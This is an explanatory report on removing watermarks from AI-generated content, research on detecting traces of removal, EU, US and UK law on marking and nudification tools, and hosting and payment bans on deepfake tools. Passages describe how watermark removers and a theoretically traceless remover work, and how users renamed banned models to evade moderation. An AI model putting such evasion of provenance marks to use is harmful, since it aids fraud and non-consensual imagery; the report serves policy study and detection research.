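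The repositories show that developers responded quickly to users' wishes. After the mark appeared, users complained and cancelled subscriptions. The developer of the most popular tool, who shared their complaint, said he had built the first version in about five hours. The demand came mostly from people who use closed commercial services. Someone who runs an open model at home can usually choose software that adds no mark.

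### Why people remove marks

Some people want a clean picture for work. A logo in the corner spoils an advertisement or a slide, so companies can charge for leaving it out. This motive doesn't explain why anyone would remove a hidden mark, which viewers can't see.

Writers object to Claude's mark because it appears whether Claude wrote a text or only helped edit it. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) describes small businesses and novelists who fear that readers will assume all their work is AI-written. Anthropic says that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the text. The developer of the most popular remover told Business Insider he was "all for content attribution" but opposed this technique because it treats authorship as all or nothing.

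Edwards, a law scholar, has limited sympathy. She thinks the problem is what readers assume, not the mark itself, and advises people whose reputations the mark could ruin to avoid Claude. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, agrees that critics are blaming the wrong thing, but he blames the EU's law, which he expects to burden mostly people who use AI properly. Both arguments can be right, because an honest novelist has more to lose from a mark than a fraudster, who will look for a tool that doesn't add one.

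Some people also want to avoid the labels that platforms put on AI content. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet filtering out content because of a watermark, rather than just labelling it. She worries that platforms will eventually treat a mark, or even a missing mark, as a sign that something is unlawful or untrue.

Some watermarks raise more serious privacy concerns than others. A mark that only labels a picture as AI-made reveals nothing about the person who made it. But a watermark can also carry a message, such as the owner's identity, and a company could use one to record which account produced a file. That could expose someone who makes political cartoons under a false name.

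People who favour open-source software object to such tracking because users of a closed service have to trust the company, whereas users of an open-source program can have its code inspected to see what it writes into their files. Developers could address this by publishing the code that adds a harmless mark, but anyone could then study it to remove the mark or forge it on a genuine recording. Keeping the method secret protects the mark but prevents users from checking what it contains.

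Deception is the motive for removing watermarks people are least likely to admit. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, showed 404 Media unmarked AI videos of a child begging for bail money and of a woman telling the local news that her polling place was closed. Nobody has counted how many people remove watermarks for each reason, and the stated reasons come mainly from people most willing to defend removal in public.

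### What removal leaves behind

People who remove a watermark to deceive someone need more than a missing watermark. They need the picture to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, therefore set three conditions that one picture has to meet at the same time:

- the software that checks for the watermark no longer finds it;
- the picture stays close to the original, according to a software measure of visual similarity;
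- a detector trained to recognise the effects of removal doesn't flag it.

They call the third condition forensic stealth and define it through a guessing game. A referee picks either a clean picture or one that has gone through the remover, with equal chances, and a detector has to say which. The detector may first study many labelled examples of both. If it guesses correctly with probability p, its advantage is

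2 × |p − ½|

which is 0 for a detector that can only guess and 1 for one that is always right. A remover has forensic stealth if no practical detector gets an advantage noticeably above 0.

The researchers tested six watermark removal methods and trained a separate detector for each. For three of the methods, they started with almost 158,000 pictures, kept half clean and ran the other half through the remover. They used smaller collections for the other three, which were slow, unpublished or limited to certain pictures. When set to flag about 1% of clean pictures by mistake, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures, and a single detector trained on all six methods caught 97.6%.

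A detector can seem to succeed for a trivial reason, such as the processed files being larger. To rule this out, the researchers resaved every picture in the same uncompressed format, which made all the files the same size. For the method they studied most closely, the detector did as well as before, while a classifier that used only file size fell to chance.

They then applied all three conditions to 150 watermarked pictures for each of five methods:

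| Removal method | Watermark gone | Close to the original | Not flagged | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 met all three conditions. Most earlier research checked only the first two, and by that standard Method A would look like a complete success, but the detector flagged every picture it produced. Method C is the worst choice for a user because it left the watermark in place in 149 pictures and added evidence of tampering, but its developers had not designed it for this type of watermark.

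Goonatilake and Ateniese also tried to build a stealthier remover, guided by their own detectors. Of its 30 pictures, 26 lost the watermark, but a separate detector flagged them all. The other four got past that detector but kept the watermark. In another test, the researchers adjusted pictures to fool one detector, and 99.97% got past it. A newly trained detector then separated these pictures perfectly from clean ones. Investigators can keep training new detectors on a published picture, which its publisher can no longer change.

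### Limits of the evidence on traces

Each detector was trained on examples from the remover it was looking for. The results don't show that it would detect a method not in its training data, and a careful fraudster would want a new or private remover. *RemTraceNet* (2026) reduces the problem by needing only a few examples of a removal process, but an investigator still has to suspect a specific process first.

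Ordinary handling also weakens the traces, because websites and phones often compress pictures when people store or share them. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector for method A caught 97% of processed pictures after light compression and 75% after heavier compression. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it caught about 28% of the heavily compressed ones.

False alarms matter because most pictures online have never had a watermark removed. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, 1,000 of which have had a watermark removed. A detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 990 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. The detector trained on all six methods caught 82.4% when its makers allowed one false alarm in 1,000. On the same million pictures, it would flag 824 correctly and 999 wrongly, so slightly fewer than half of its flags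 would be correct.

The researchers also gave their detectors harmless pictures that had gone through a light version of the same kind of processing, and the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend treating a flag as a reason to inspect a picture more closely, not as proof that someone removed a mark. Even a correct flag doesn't show why someone removed the mark, because a novelist who dislikes labels and a fraudster would leave the same trace.

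*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It looked for consistent signs of removal in pictures that had lost their watermarks, found no obvious ones, and called detecting removal an open problem. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a network trained on tens of thousands of examples can detect traces that researchers looking for obvious faults would miss. The papers also used different watermarks and partly different removal methods, so some methods may leave fewer traces.

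A watermark can in theory be removed without a trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese divide a picture into the content the user wants to keep and the fine detail that can vary without spoiling it. If a remover kept the content and replaced the detail with a fresh selection from exactly the range found in clean pictures with the same content, its output would be statistically identical to those pictures. A detector could then flag it no more often than it flags clean pictures by mistake. The researchers proved this for an idealised remover, but they don't know how to build one for a real image generator.

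### Unmarked, unflagged and unnoticed

An image may have no watermark, trigger no detector or raise no doubts in viewers, and a user can achieve one of these without the others.

Someone who runs an open model without a watermark produces images that have no watermark to remove. Research on the traces left by removal doesn't help identify these images, so an investigator needs a general detector of synthetic images instead.

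Detectors can catch a fake even without a watermark, as Müller and Debus found when they tested a commercial speech detector. But they prepared the clips themselves, so their test doesn't show how well the detector would work on a poor recording of a real scam call.

Hidden marks have little effect on whether people notice a fake, but removing a visible logo takes away a warning. Shortly after Sora 2's release, an AI-generated clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway spread on TikTok. A copy without a watermark received almost 5 million likes, and Tobac said that many usually careful commenters had believed it. People can also spot a fake that passes every technical check, such as an unmarked picture of someone with six fingers.

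Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that marks and detectors can give people false confidence in content marked as genuine. The risk grows as marking becomes more common. If most people expected a mark on AI pictures, an unmarked fake from an open model would look more trustworthy than it does now.

Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat evidence that somebody used a watermark removal tool as very damaging. Other lawyers cite the existence of such tools to argue that a watermark proves nothing.

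### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law amending the Act to 27 July. The same law also bans nudification tools. A company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

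The law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Anthropic marks such text too, because its method can't easily tell editing from writing. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* promises marks on output from every Claude model launched since 2 August. The company has so far opened its detector only to a limited group, including some businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

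Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that anyone who deploys a system that makes deepfakes must also disclose them openly to viewers, and that the provider's hidden mark doesn't meet this duty. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act doesn't apply to deployers acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so a hobbyist who makes a face-swap video at home for private use doesn't have to disclose it.

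An open-source licence does not exempt anyone from Article 50. Its effect on the people who make and use open tools depends on what they publish:

| Who | Does Article 50 require them to mark output? |
|---|---|
| A developer who publishes only a model's weights | No, but the Commission encourages it |
| A developer who offers a complete generator under their own name | Yes, even if the code is open source |
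| A website that runs somebody else's open model under its own name | Yes |
| A person who uses the tool at home | No |
| A developer who publishes a tool for removing marks | No |

Deep-Live-Cam's developers wrote that they might add watermarks or shut down if the law required it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act probably does now require a mark where the program can be downloaded in the EU. The requirement would be hard to enforce against a volunteer project, especially when some contributors are anonymous and anyone can publish a fork without the mark. A regulator could more easily act against a company that sells access to the same software.

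Article 50 requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a mark doesn't have to be impossible to remove. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) and a voluntary code of practice explain what this means. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate for showing compliance. Edwards concludes that a working remover would not put Anthropic in breach if the company had chosen a cautious method, and notes that this same caution angered many of its users.

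### Laws on removal tools

Edwards thinks the AI Act doesn't cover people who only publish removal tools, because they don't supply an AI system. They could be in breach of contract if they also use the service whose mark they remove. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users from bypassing its protective measures, so the company could suspend a developer's account or sue, although Edwards doubts it would want the bad publicity.

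Criminal law is an even weaker threat. In the UK it is a crime to make or supply a tool likely to help somebody hack a computer, but a prosecutor must prove intent, and removing a mark from one's own file is probably not hacking. Edwards points out that every text editor can remove metadata. A developer who made money from a remover might find it harder to argue that it serves the public interest.

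California's AI Transparency Act, which also came into force on 2 August 2026, imposes duties on companies and platforms. From 2027 it will require large platforms to offer a free tool for detecting marks. Platforms with more than a million users will also have to avoid stripping marks from the content they host, as far as technically feasible. This would help marked pictures keep their marks as people share them, but it won't affect pictures that an open tool produced without one. The act contains no criminal provisions for individual developers, so it poses little legal risk to somebody who publishes a tool for removing marks.

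## Hosting rules, takedowns and where the tools go next

Most laws place few limits on people who publish watermark removers or face-swap programs. But nearly all these developers rely on a hosting site, which can act within hours under its own rules.

### What a host can act on

Deleting a project's files is the bluntest measure a hosting platform can take. It can also leave the project out of its search results, make the developer rewrite the description, ban links to certain sites, cut off payments, or withdraw the free computing time that lets visitors run a model in a browser. None of this affects someone who already has the program on their own computer. But a beginner may need a search that finds the tool, a page that explains it, a link to people who can help, and the use of someone else's graphics card, and losing any one of these may put them off.

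Hugging Face had to choose between these measures in 2022, after the machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded an open language model called GPT-4chan. He had trained it on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board and let it post over 30,000 messages there. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, the company's chief executive was at first willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click installation. People who study hate speech could still have downloaded the files, but casual use would have been harder. The staff, who had no content policy for such a case, eventually blocked access completely, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

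A model is harder to moderate than a picture because moderators can't tell from the file how it will be used. They have to guess what people will make with it, usually from the name, description and sample images, all of which the uploader controls.

### GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, published in April 2024, GitHub proposed banning any project that was designed for, encouraged or suggested the use of synthetic media to make non-consensual intimate imagery, misinformation or disinformation. It was worried about that year's elections, fake robocalls and several well-known cases of sexual deepfakes. It modelled the rule on its malware policy, which lets researchers share code that exploits a security flaw but bars projects that people are using in active attacks.

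The public had 30 days to comment on GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, and many of the replies were hostile. One commenter asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion and pointed out that exempting it would leave one of the most common deepfake tools untouched. A GitHub employee answered that the rule would affect only tools made specifically for the banned content and projects that encouraged it, not general-purpose tools. The commenter's criticism is fair, but a rule that covered Stable Diffusion would also have affected everyone who uses it for ordinary pictures.

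Another commenter expected developers to describe their tools as something else and thought GitHub should target the finished images. But GitHub hosts few of those images, so a rule against them would do little. A third asked why GitHub was acting against deepfake tools when it had refused to remove programs for cheating in online games. GitHub replied that it was making no further policy changes at that time.

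The developer of DeepFaceLab wrote in the thread that GitHub was going to remove his repository in three days, although the repository had no direct links to intimate content. He predicted that such removals would drive researchers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. He also wrote that he had spent several years on a new face-replacement method, which he had intended to publish but would now give only to "VIP customers".

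The GitHub employee replied that the company wanted the project to stay public and could allow more time. The company expected only that projects would not link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery. The developer said GitHub's support staff had told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that the links led only to the forum, not the videos, and that nothing guaranteed his repository would survive the next policy change.

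His threat shows how a hosting rule could change what developers build in public. If he carried it out, film-makers and detection researchers lost access to the new method unless they paid, while a fraudster with money could still buy it. The thread doesn't show whether he did, and he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Developers also hold back better versions without any pressure from a host, as InsightFace did with its sharper face-swap models.

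GitHub acted against DeepFaceLab in August 2024, but accounts conflict on whether the repository was removed or only archived, which would leave it read-only with code anyone can still copy. The thread doesn't settle this, since it includes a deadline, a request to drop some links and an offer of more time, but no evidence of a removal. The difference matters little to existing users, who already have the program, but newcomers would have to look elsewhere for it if the page were deleted.

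The links were a sensible target. Removing them would have closed beginners' route to MrDeepFakes without changing a line of the program.

### What the current rule leaves out

By May 2026, GitHub had changed its rule to mention large language models as well as other synthetic media tools. The rule now names three kinds of banned content: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It no longer lists disinformation.

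GitHub's rule limits tools for people who want sexual images, but it doesn't mention removing watermarks or evading detectors. A developer can therefore publish a watermark remover without breaking the rule, which is consistent with the thousands of stars that such repositories collected in August 2026. Publishing a voice cloner and boasting that relatives can't tell it from the real person wouldn't break this rule either, though other GitHub rules might apply.

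GitHub decides whether a project breaks the rule by looking at its configuration, marketing, documentation, links to other sites and the kind of help its maintainers give. This makes sense, since a face swapper for film and one for pornography may have identical code, but it also lets developers comply largely by changing how they present a project. Deep-Live-Cam's developers dropped the word "uncensored" from its description within months of the rule taking effect, though they never said that the rule was the reason. ReActor's developer went further and added a nudity detector.

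Changing how a program is presented has some value, because one that is no longer advertised for making sexual images will attract fewer people who want them, and a beginner may not realise that it can make them.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models made to recreate real people, whatever their stated purpose, under pressure from card payment processors. A processor can refuse to do business with a site without examining any model or proving that anyone misused it, and that is a serious threat to a site that depends on card payments.

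Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing the models, and its users had already begun saving copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a Discord group with hundreds of members who downloaded models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Members gave the copies generic names, such as "Test model", so that neither moderators nor ordinary visitors could tell whom a model depicted. A separate website kept the original names and sample images.

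Wagner and Cetinic gave the reporter a list of the deleted models. Each entry included the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, which stays the same when somebody renames the file. Using the list, the reporter found copies of more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after 404 Media's article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online. One, for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness, had been available for almost five months. Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face links to the models they had found. The company removed some but did not ban the users who had uploaded the most, and other models from those accounts stayed online.

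Hugging Face's rules ban sexual content made without consent but do not explicitly ban models of real people, so moderators have to judge the purpose of files with meaningless names. They could have made more progress by looking at accounts, because Transformer found that a few users had apparently uploaded much of the collection.

### Why 5,000 is not exactly one in seven

The press release *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports nearly 35,000 deepfake models. The 5,000 copies equal about one-seventh of that number, but this is only a rough comparison of scale because the two figures don't describe the same set of models.

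The Oxford count covers models that creators had tagged "Celebrity". The reporter used a list of everything Civitai deleted under its new policy, which Wagner and Cetinic put at 50,000 or more. The copies amount to at most a tenth of that total.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between 35,000 and 50,000. Creators were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month by December 2024, so five more months at that rate would add about 12,000. Civitai may also have deleted models of real people that never had the celebrity tag.

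The 5,000 figure is also a minimum. Members of the Discord group were still uploading when 404 Media published its article, the reporter searched for copies on only one site, and people who had already downloaded a model from Civitai did not need a new copy. If the group saved the most popular models first, those models could account for most of the downloads even though they were only a tenth of the files.

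Even so, the ban made searching harder. Before May 2025, anybody could type an actress's name into Civitai and see sample pictures. Afterwards, a search for the same name on Hugging Face would not find these copies, and people had to know about the separate website.

### The end of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes closed in the same month. In a closing notice quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, its operators said they were closing because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and data loss had made it impossible to continue. They said they would not relaunch the site and that any successor claiming to be theirs would be fake.

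Nobody has established which provider withdrew or why. The site closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, on 28 April. The provider may have reacted to the vote, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Besides its videos, the closure removed the forum's free celebrity facesets, the main guide to DeepFaceLab and years of answers to technical questions. Members may have saved parts of this technical material, but beginners could no longer find it all in one place.

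### Measuring whether the activity moved

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the vote and the closure reduced sexual deepfakes elsewhere. They collected weekly activity from three sites over 48 weeks between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan's Adult Requests board. They withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes of well-known people, and Website B is an image site where users tag their own uploads.

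A simple comparison of posts before and after would be misleading, because a site may be growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the two events. It combines other sections of the same site, such as ordinary pornography, into an artificial twin of the deepfake section. The method picks a weight for each ordinary section so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. After that date, the effect in any week is

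gap = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, the Xs are the numbers in the ordinary sections and the ws are the weights. Suppose two ordinary sections receive 1,000 and 3,000 posts in a week and have weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The twin then has 2,500 posts. If the deepfake section has 3,200, the gap is 700.

A gap can also arise by chance. To check, the researchers divided the average squared gap after 28 April by the average squared gap before it, which measures how much worse the twin fitted after the events. They repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if it had been the one affected. If the deepfake section has the largest ratio, chance is a less likely explanation. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections tested, so ranking first among 27 gives 1/27, or 0.037.

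| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
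| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. The gaps are averages over the 23 weeks after the vote. They equal about half of the section's usual weekly posts on Website A, a third on 4chan and a tenth in the AI-generated section of Website B.

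The researchers conclude that the events moved activity between sites without suppressing it. They found no decline distinguishable from chance, and the increases lasted for months. On 4chan, they read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images, so most of the growth there was probably in such requests.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The 4chan result is the weakest of the increases. With only ten boards in the final comparison, the p-value could not fall below 0.100, so the researchers counted 0.100 as significant, although the usual threshold is 0.05. The site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and users may have returned to some boards faster than to others.

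On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers repeated the calculation from 16 March, the date by which the UK's Online Safety Act required many websites to assess their risks. The average gap barely changed, at 762.7 posts a week, and the ratio rose from 79.1 to 634.9, so the earlier date fits the break better. Users may have anticipated the US law or reacted to the British one, or something unrelated could have started the rise.

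Better software is one possible explanation, since the video model Wan had come out only weeks earlier. The method removes any change that affects every section of a site equally, but a better video model would increase fakes far more than ordinary pornography. The artificial twin can't separate that increase from the effect of a closure.

Website B's results depend partly on tags. If users switched from tagging fakes as "Celebrities" to tagging them as "AI-generated", the fall of 64.8 posts a week in the celebrity section could explain more than half of the rise of 102.7 in the AI section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that tagging habits may have changed. Posts can also carry several tags, so adding up the numbers in the table could count some posts more than once. A picture with the AI tag doesn't necessarily show a real person.

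### Whether displacement was complete

Displacement would be complete if the activity that moved to other sites equalled the activity lost on the closed one:

displacement = activity gained elsewhere because of the closure ÷ activity lost at the closed site

A result of 1 would mean that the closure did not reduce total activity, and 0.4 would mean that three-fifths of the activity disappeared. The study does not provide either number. The researchers counted posts on the three sites but did not follow individual users from MrDeepFakes, so they can't tell how many new contributors came from there.

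A rough calculation suggests that displacement was not the only cause of the growth. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from its opening in 2018 to late 2023, an average of about 160 a week. Activity was probably higher by 2025, but Website A's gain of 737 posts a week is more than four times that average. Former MrDeepFakes members would have had to post much more than before to account for the whole gain.

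Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that each of the three sites recorded more activity in a year than MrDeepFakes did in its lifetime. But Website B's AI-generated section had 43,981 posts, fewer than MrDeepFakes, so the claim holds for that site only if other, overlapping sections are included.

The study also covers posts and contributors, not viewers. Most people who watched videos on MrDeepFakes never posted, so the counts would miss viewers who did not look for another site after it closed. The closure could have reduced the number of people who watched fakes even if the number of fakes stayed the same or rose.

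Evidence from earlier cases is also mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the effects of two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed afterwards, but within months advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites. They also cite studies in which bans by Reddit and Twitter reduced activity and abusive language on the platforms themselves. The 2018 ban on Reddit's deepfake forum slowed the community but did not end it.

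How a site handles complaints may affect where people go. Website A has no formal way to request removal and appears to run on infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B publishes contact details and generally seems to comply with requests, and its gain was much smaller. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anybody could process a complaint. Three sites are too few to prove a pattern, but people who fear takedowns have reason to prefer a site that ignores removal requests.

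### Bans on nudification tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including synthetic ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly after a complaint. It does not cover the software used to make them. Transformer reported in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing such tools.

The EU and the UK have since done so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took its final form on 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

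The ban applies to developers who intend their system to produce such material, and to those who fail to take reasonable and adequate measures against it when it is a foreseeable and reproducible result. An image generator with good safeguards therefore remains legal even if somebody occasionally defeats them. Lawmakers list filters, refusal training and cleaned training data among the acceptable measures.

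Under the ban, regulators judging an open-source tool's safeguards have to consider whether users could foreseeably get around them "without significant technical modification". A nudity filter that users can turn off in a menu would probably fail this test. A filter that only a programmer can remove has a better chance of passing, although the phrase leaves room for argument. The regulation also requires corrective action after reported misuse, but only what is reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer can't recall copies that users have already downloaded, but could fix the next version.

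Anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the unfiltered fork as a new system, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, had warned lawmakers against making open-source developers liable for every possible misuse, because that would hinder research and leave the market to a few large companies.

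The law is less clear for someone who shares only weights or a LoRA. Writing for a Swedish digital-rights group, Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that sharing a LoRA made for undressing people is illegal in the EU, but concedes that the ban may not apply to the distribution of weights in the same way. A LoRA doesn't work without other software, so on its own it may not count as an AI system. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version may help settle this.

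Alexandersson also thinks that a person who makes such images on a home computer directly violates the AI Act. That is doubtful, because the act exempts purely personal use. National criminal law is a more likely basis for prosecution, as he acknowledges.

The ban contains no separate duty for hosts. A site that only stores files doesn't obviously place a system on the market, though it may have to remove illegal content under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Demos on Hugging Face, few of which have a filter, may be more likely to fall under the ban than stored files, because they come with an interface and run on the company's computers. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent its questions to Google, Apple and Meta, and named no site that hosts models.

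In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It creates an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that can generate fake intimate images of a person, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. In open-source projects, "adapting" could apply to someone who alters a fork or trains a LoRA. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a separate offence for AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material.

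UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported, the day after the Act became law, that supplying nudification tools was already illegal. But DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, so the start date of the nudification offence needs separate confirmation.

| Law | What it targets | Does it reach someone who publishes an open-source nudification tool? | What it requires of platforms |
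|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing intimate images without consent | No | Remove images promptly after a complaint |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Supplying or using a system that makes such images | Yes for a complete program, unclear for weights or a LoRA alone | No separate duty, but the Digital Services Act may apply |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Making, adapting or supplying a tool | Yes, once the offence is in force | Remove reported images and copies within 48 hours |

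As with the duty to mark output, enforcement will be hardest against anonymous volunteers. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities share responsibility for enforcement. Germany's share is handled by the Federal Network Agency, which has received just over 40 new staff positions for its AI duties, according to Köver.

### What bans cost and what they achieve

Bans restrict people who have done nothing wrong. When Civitai deleted its models of real people, it removed two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody could have used for satire. An actor could no longer share a LoRA of his own face there. Alexandersson expects hosts to remove too much, since they might face a huge fine for a mistaken approval but lose almost nothing from a mistaken deletion. He also fears that users will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries, which may carry new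 risks.

GitHub made a related argument for keeping most deepfake code public. Researchers need to examine a tool to detect its output, and they can't if its developer moves to private channels. This is a good reason to tolerate general face-swap programs, but a much weaker one to host thousands of LoRAs of named actresses, because detection researchers can train their own on people who consent.

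Payment bans also have side effects and workarounds. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after card companies withdrew. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found nudification websites that displayed the logos of familiar payment companies but often routed the money through cryptocurrency services. Some also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Payment bans have even less effect on someone who shares a fork for free, because there are no payments to block.

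But commercial services need a steady flow of new customers, and most of those customers won't learn a workaround. The institute identified 181 nudification websites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The ten largest got about 25% of their visits from search engines and 16% from links on other sites. If search engines stopped listing them, they could lose up to a quarter of their visits at once. About half of their visits came from people who went directly to the site, though some of those people had presumably first found it through a search.

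App stores offer a clearer example. In March 2026 the institute's researchers could easily find nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores with common search terms. By June the same searches no longer returned them. The apps may have survived under other names, and people who had already installed one could perhaps still use it. But a teenager who heard about the apps at school and searched for one in June was much less likely to find it.

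Bans are more likely to stop someone like that teenager, who had only a passing impulse and a phone, than the members of the Civitai archive group, who had the skills, time and mutual help to recover from a ban with some weeks of work. A ban that stops only casual users may still prevent a great deal of harm, since a single picture of a classmate can be enough to cause it. It will do much less to stop providers who make hundreds of images for others.

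Where a tool goes next also depends on what its users need. Free code is easy to move to another host, as the copies of VibeVoice show. A service that generates images needs powerful computers and a way to charge customers, so it has fewer places to go. The institute found that many nudification websites shared hosting and appeared to belong to a smaller number of operators, which makes them more vulnerable to takedowns than the same number of independent sites would be.

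Civitai and Hugging Face could measure much of this. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so the companies could match copies to banned models and compare downloads before and after the ban. If the copies had a small fraction of the original downloads, the ban would have cut casual use even though the files survived. If downloads soon returned to their old level, hiding the names would have made little difference.
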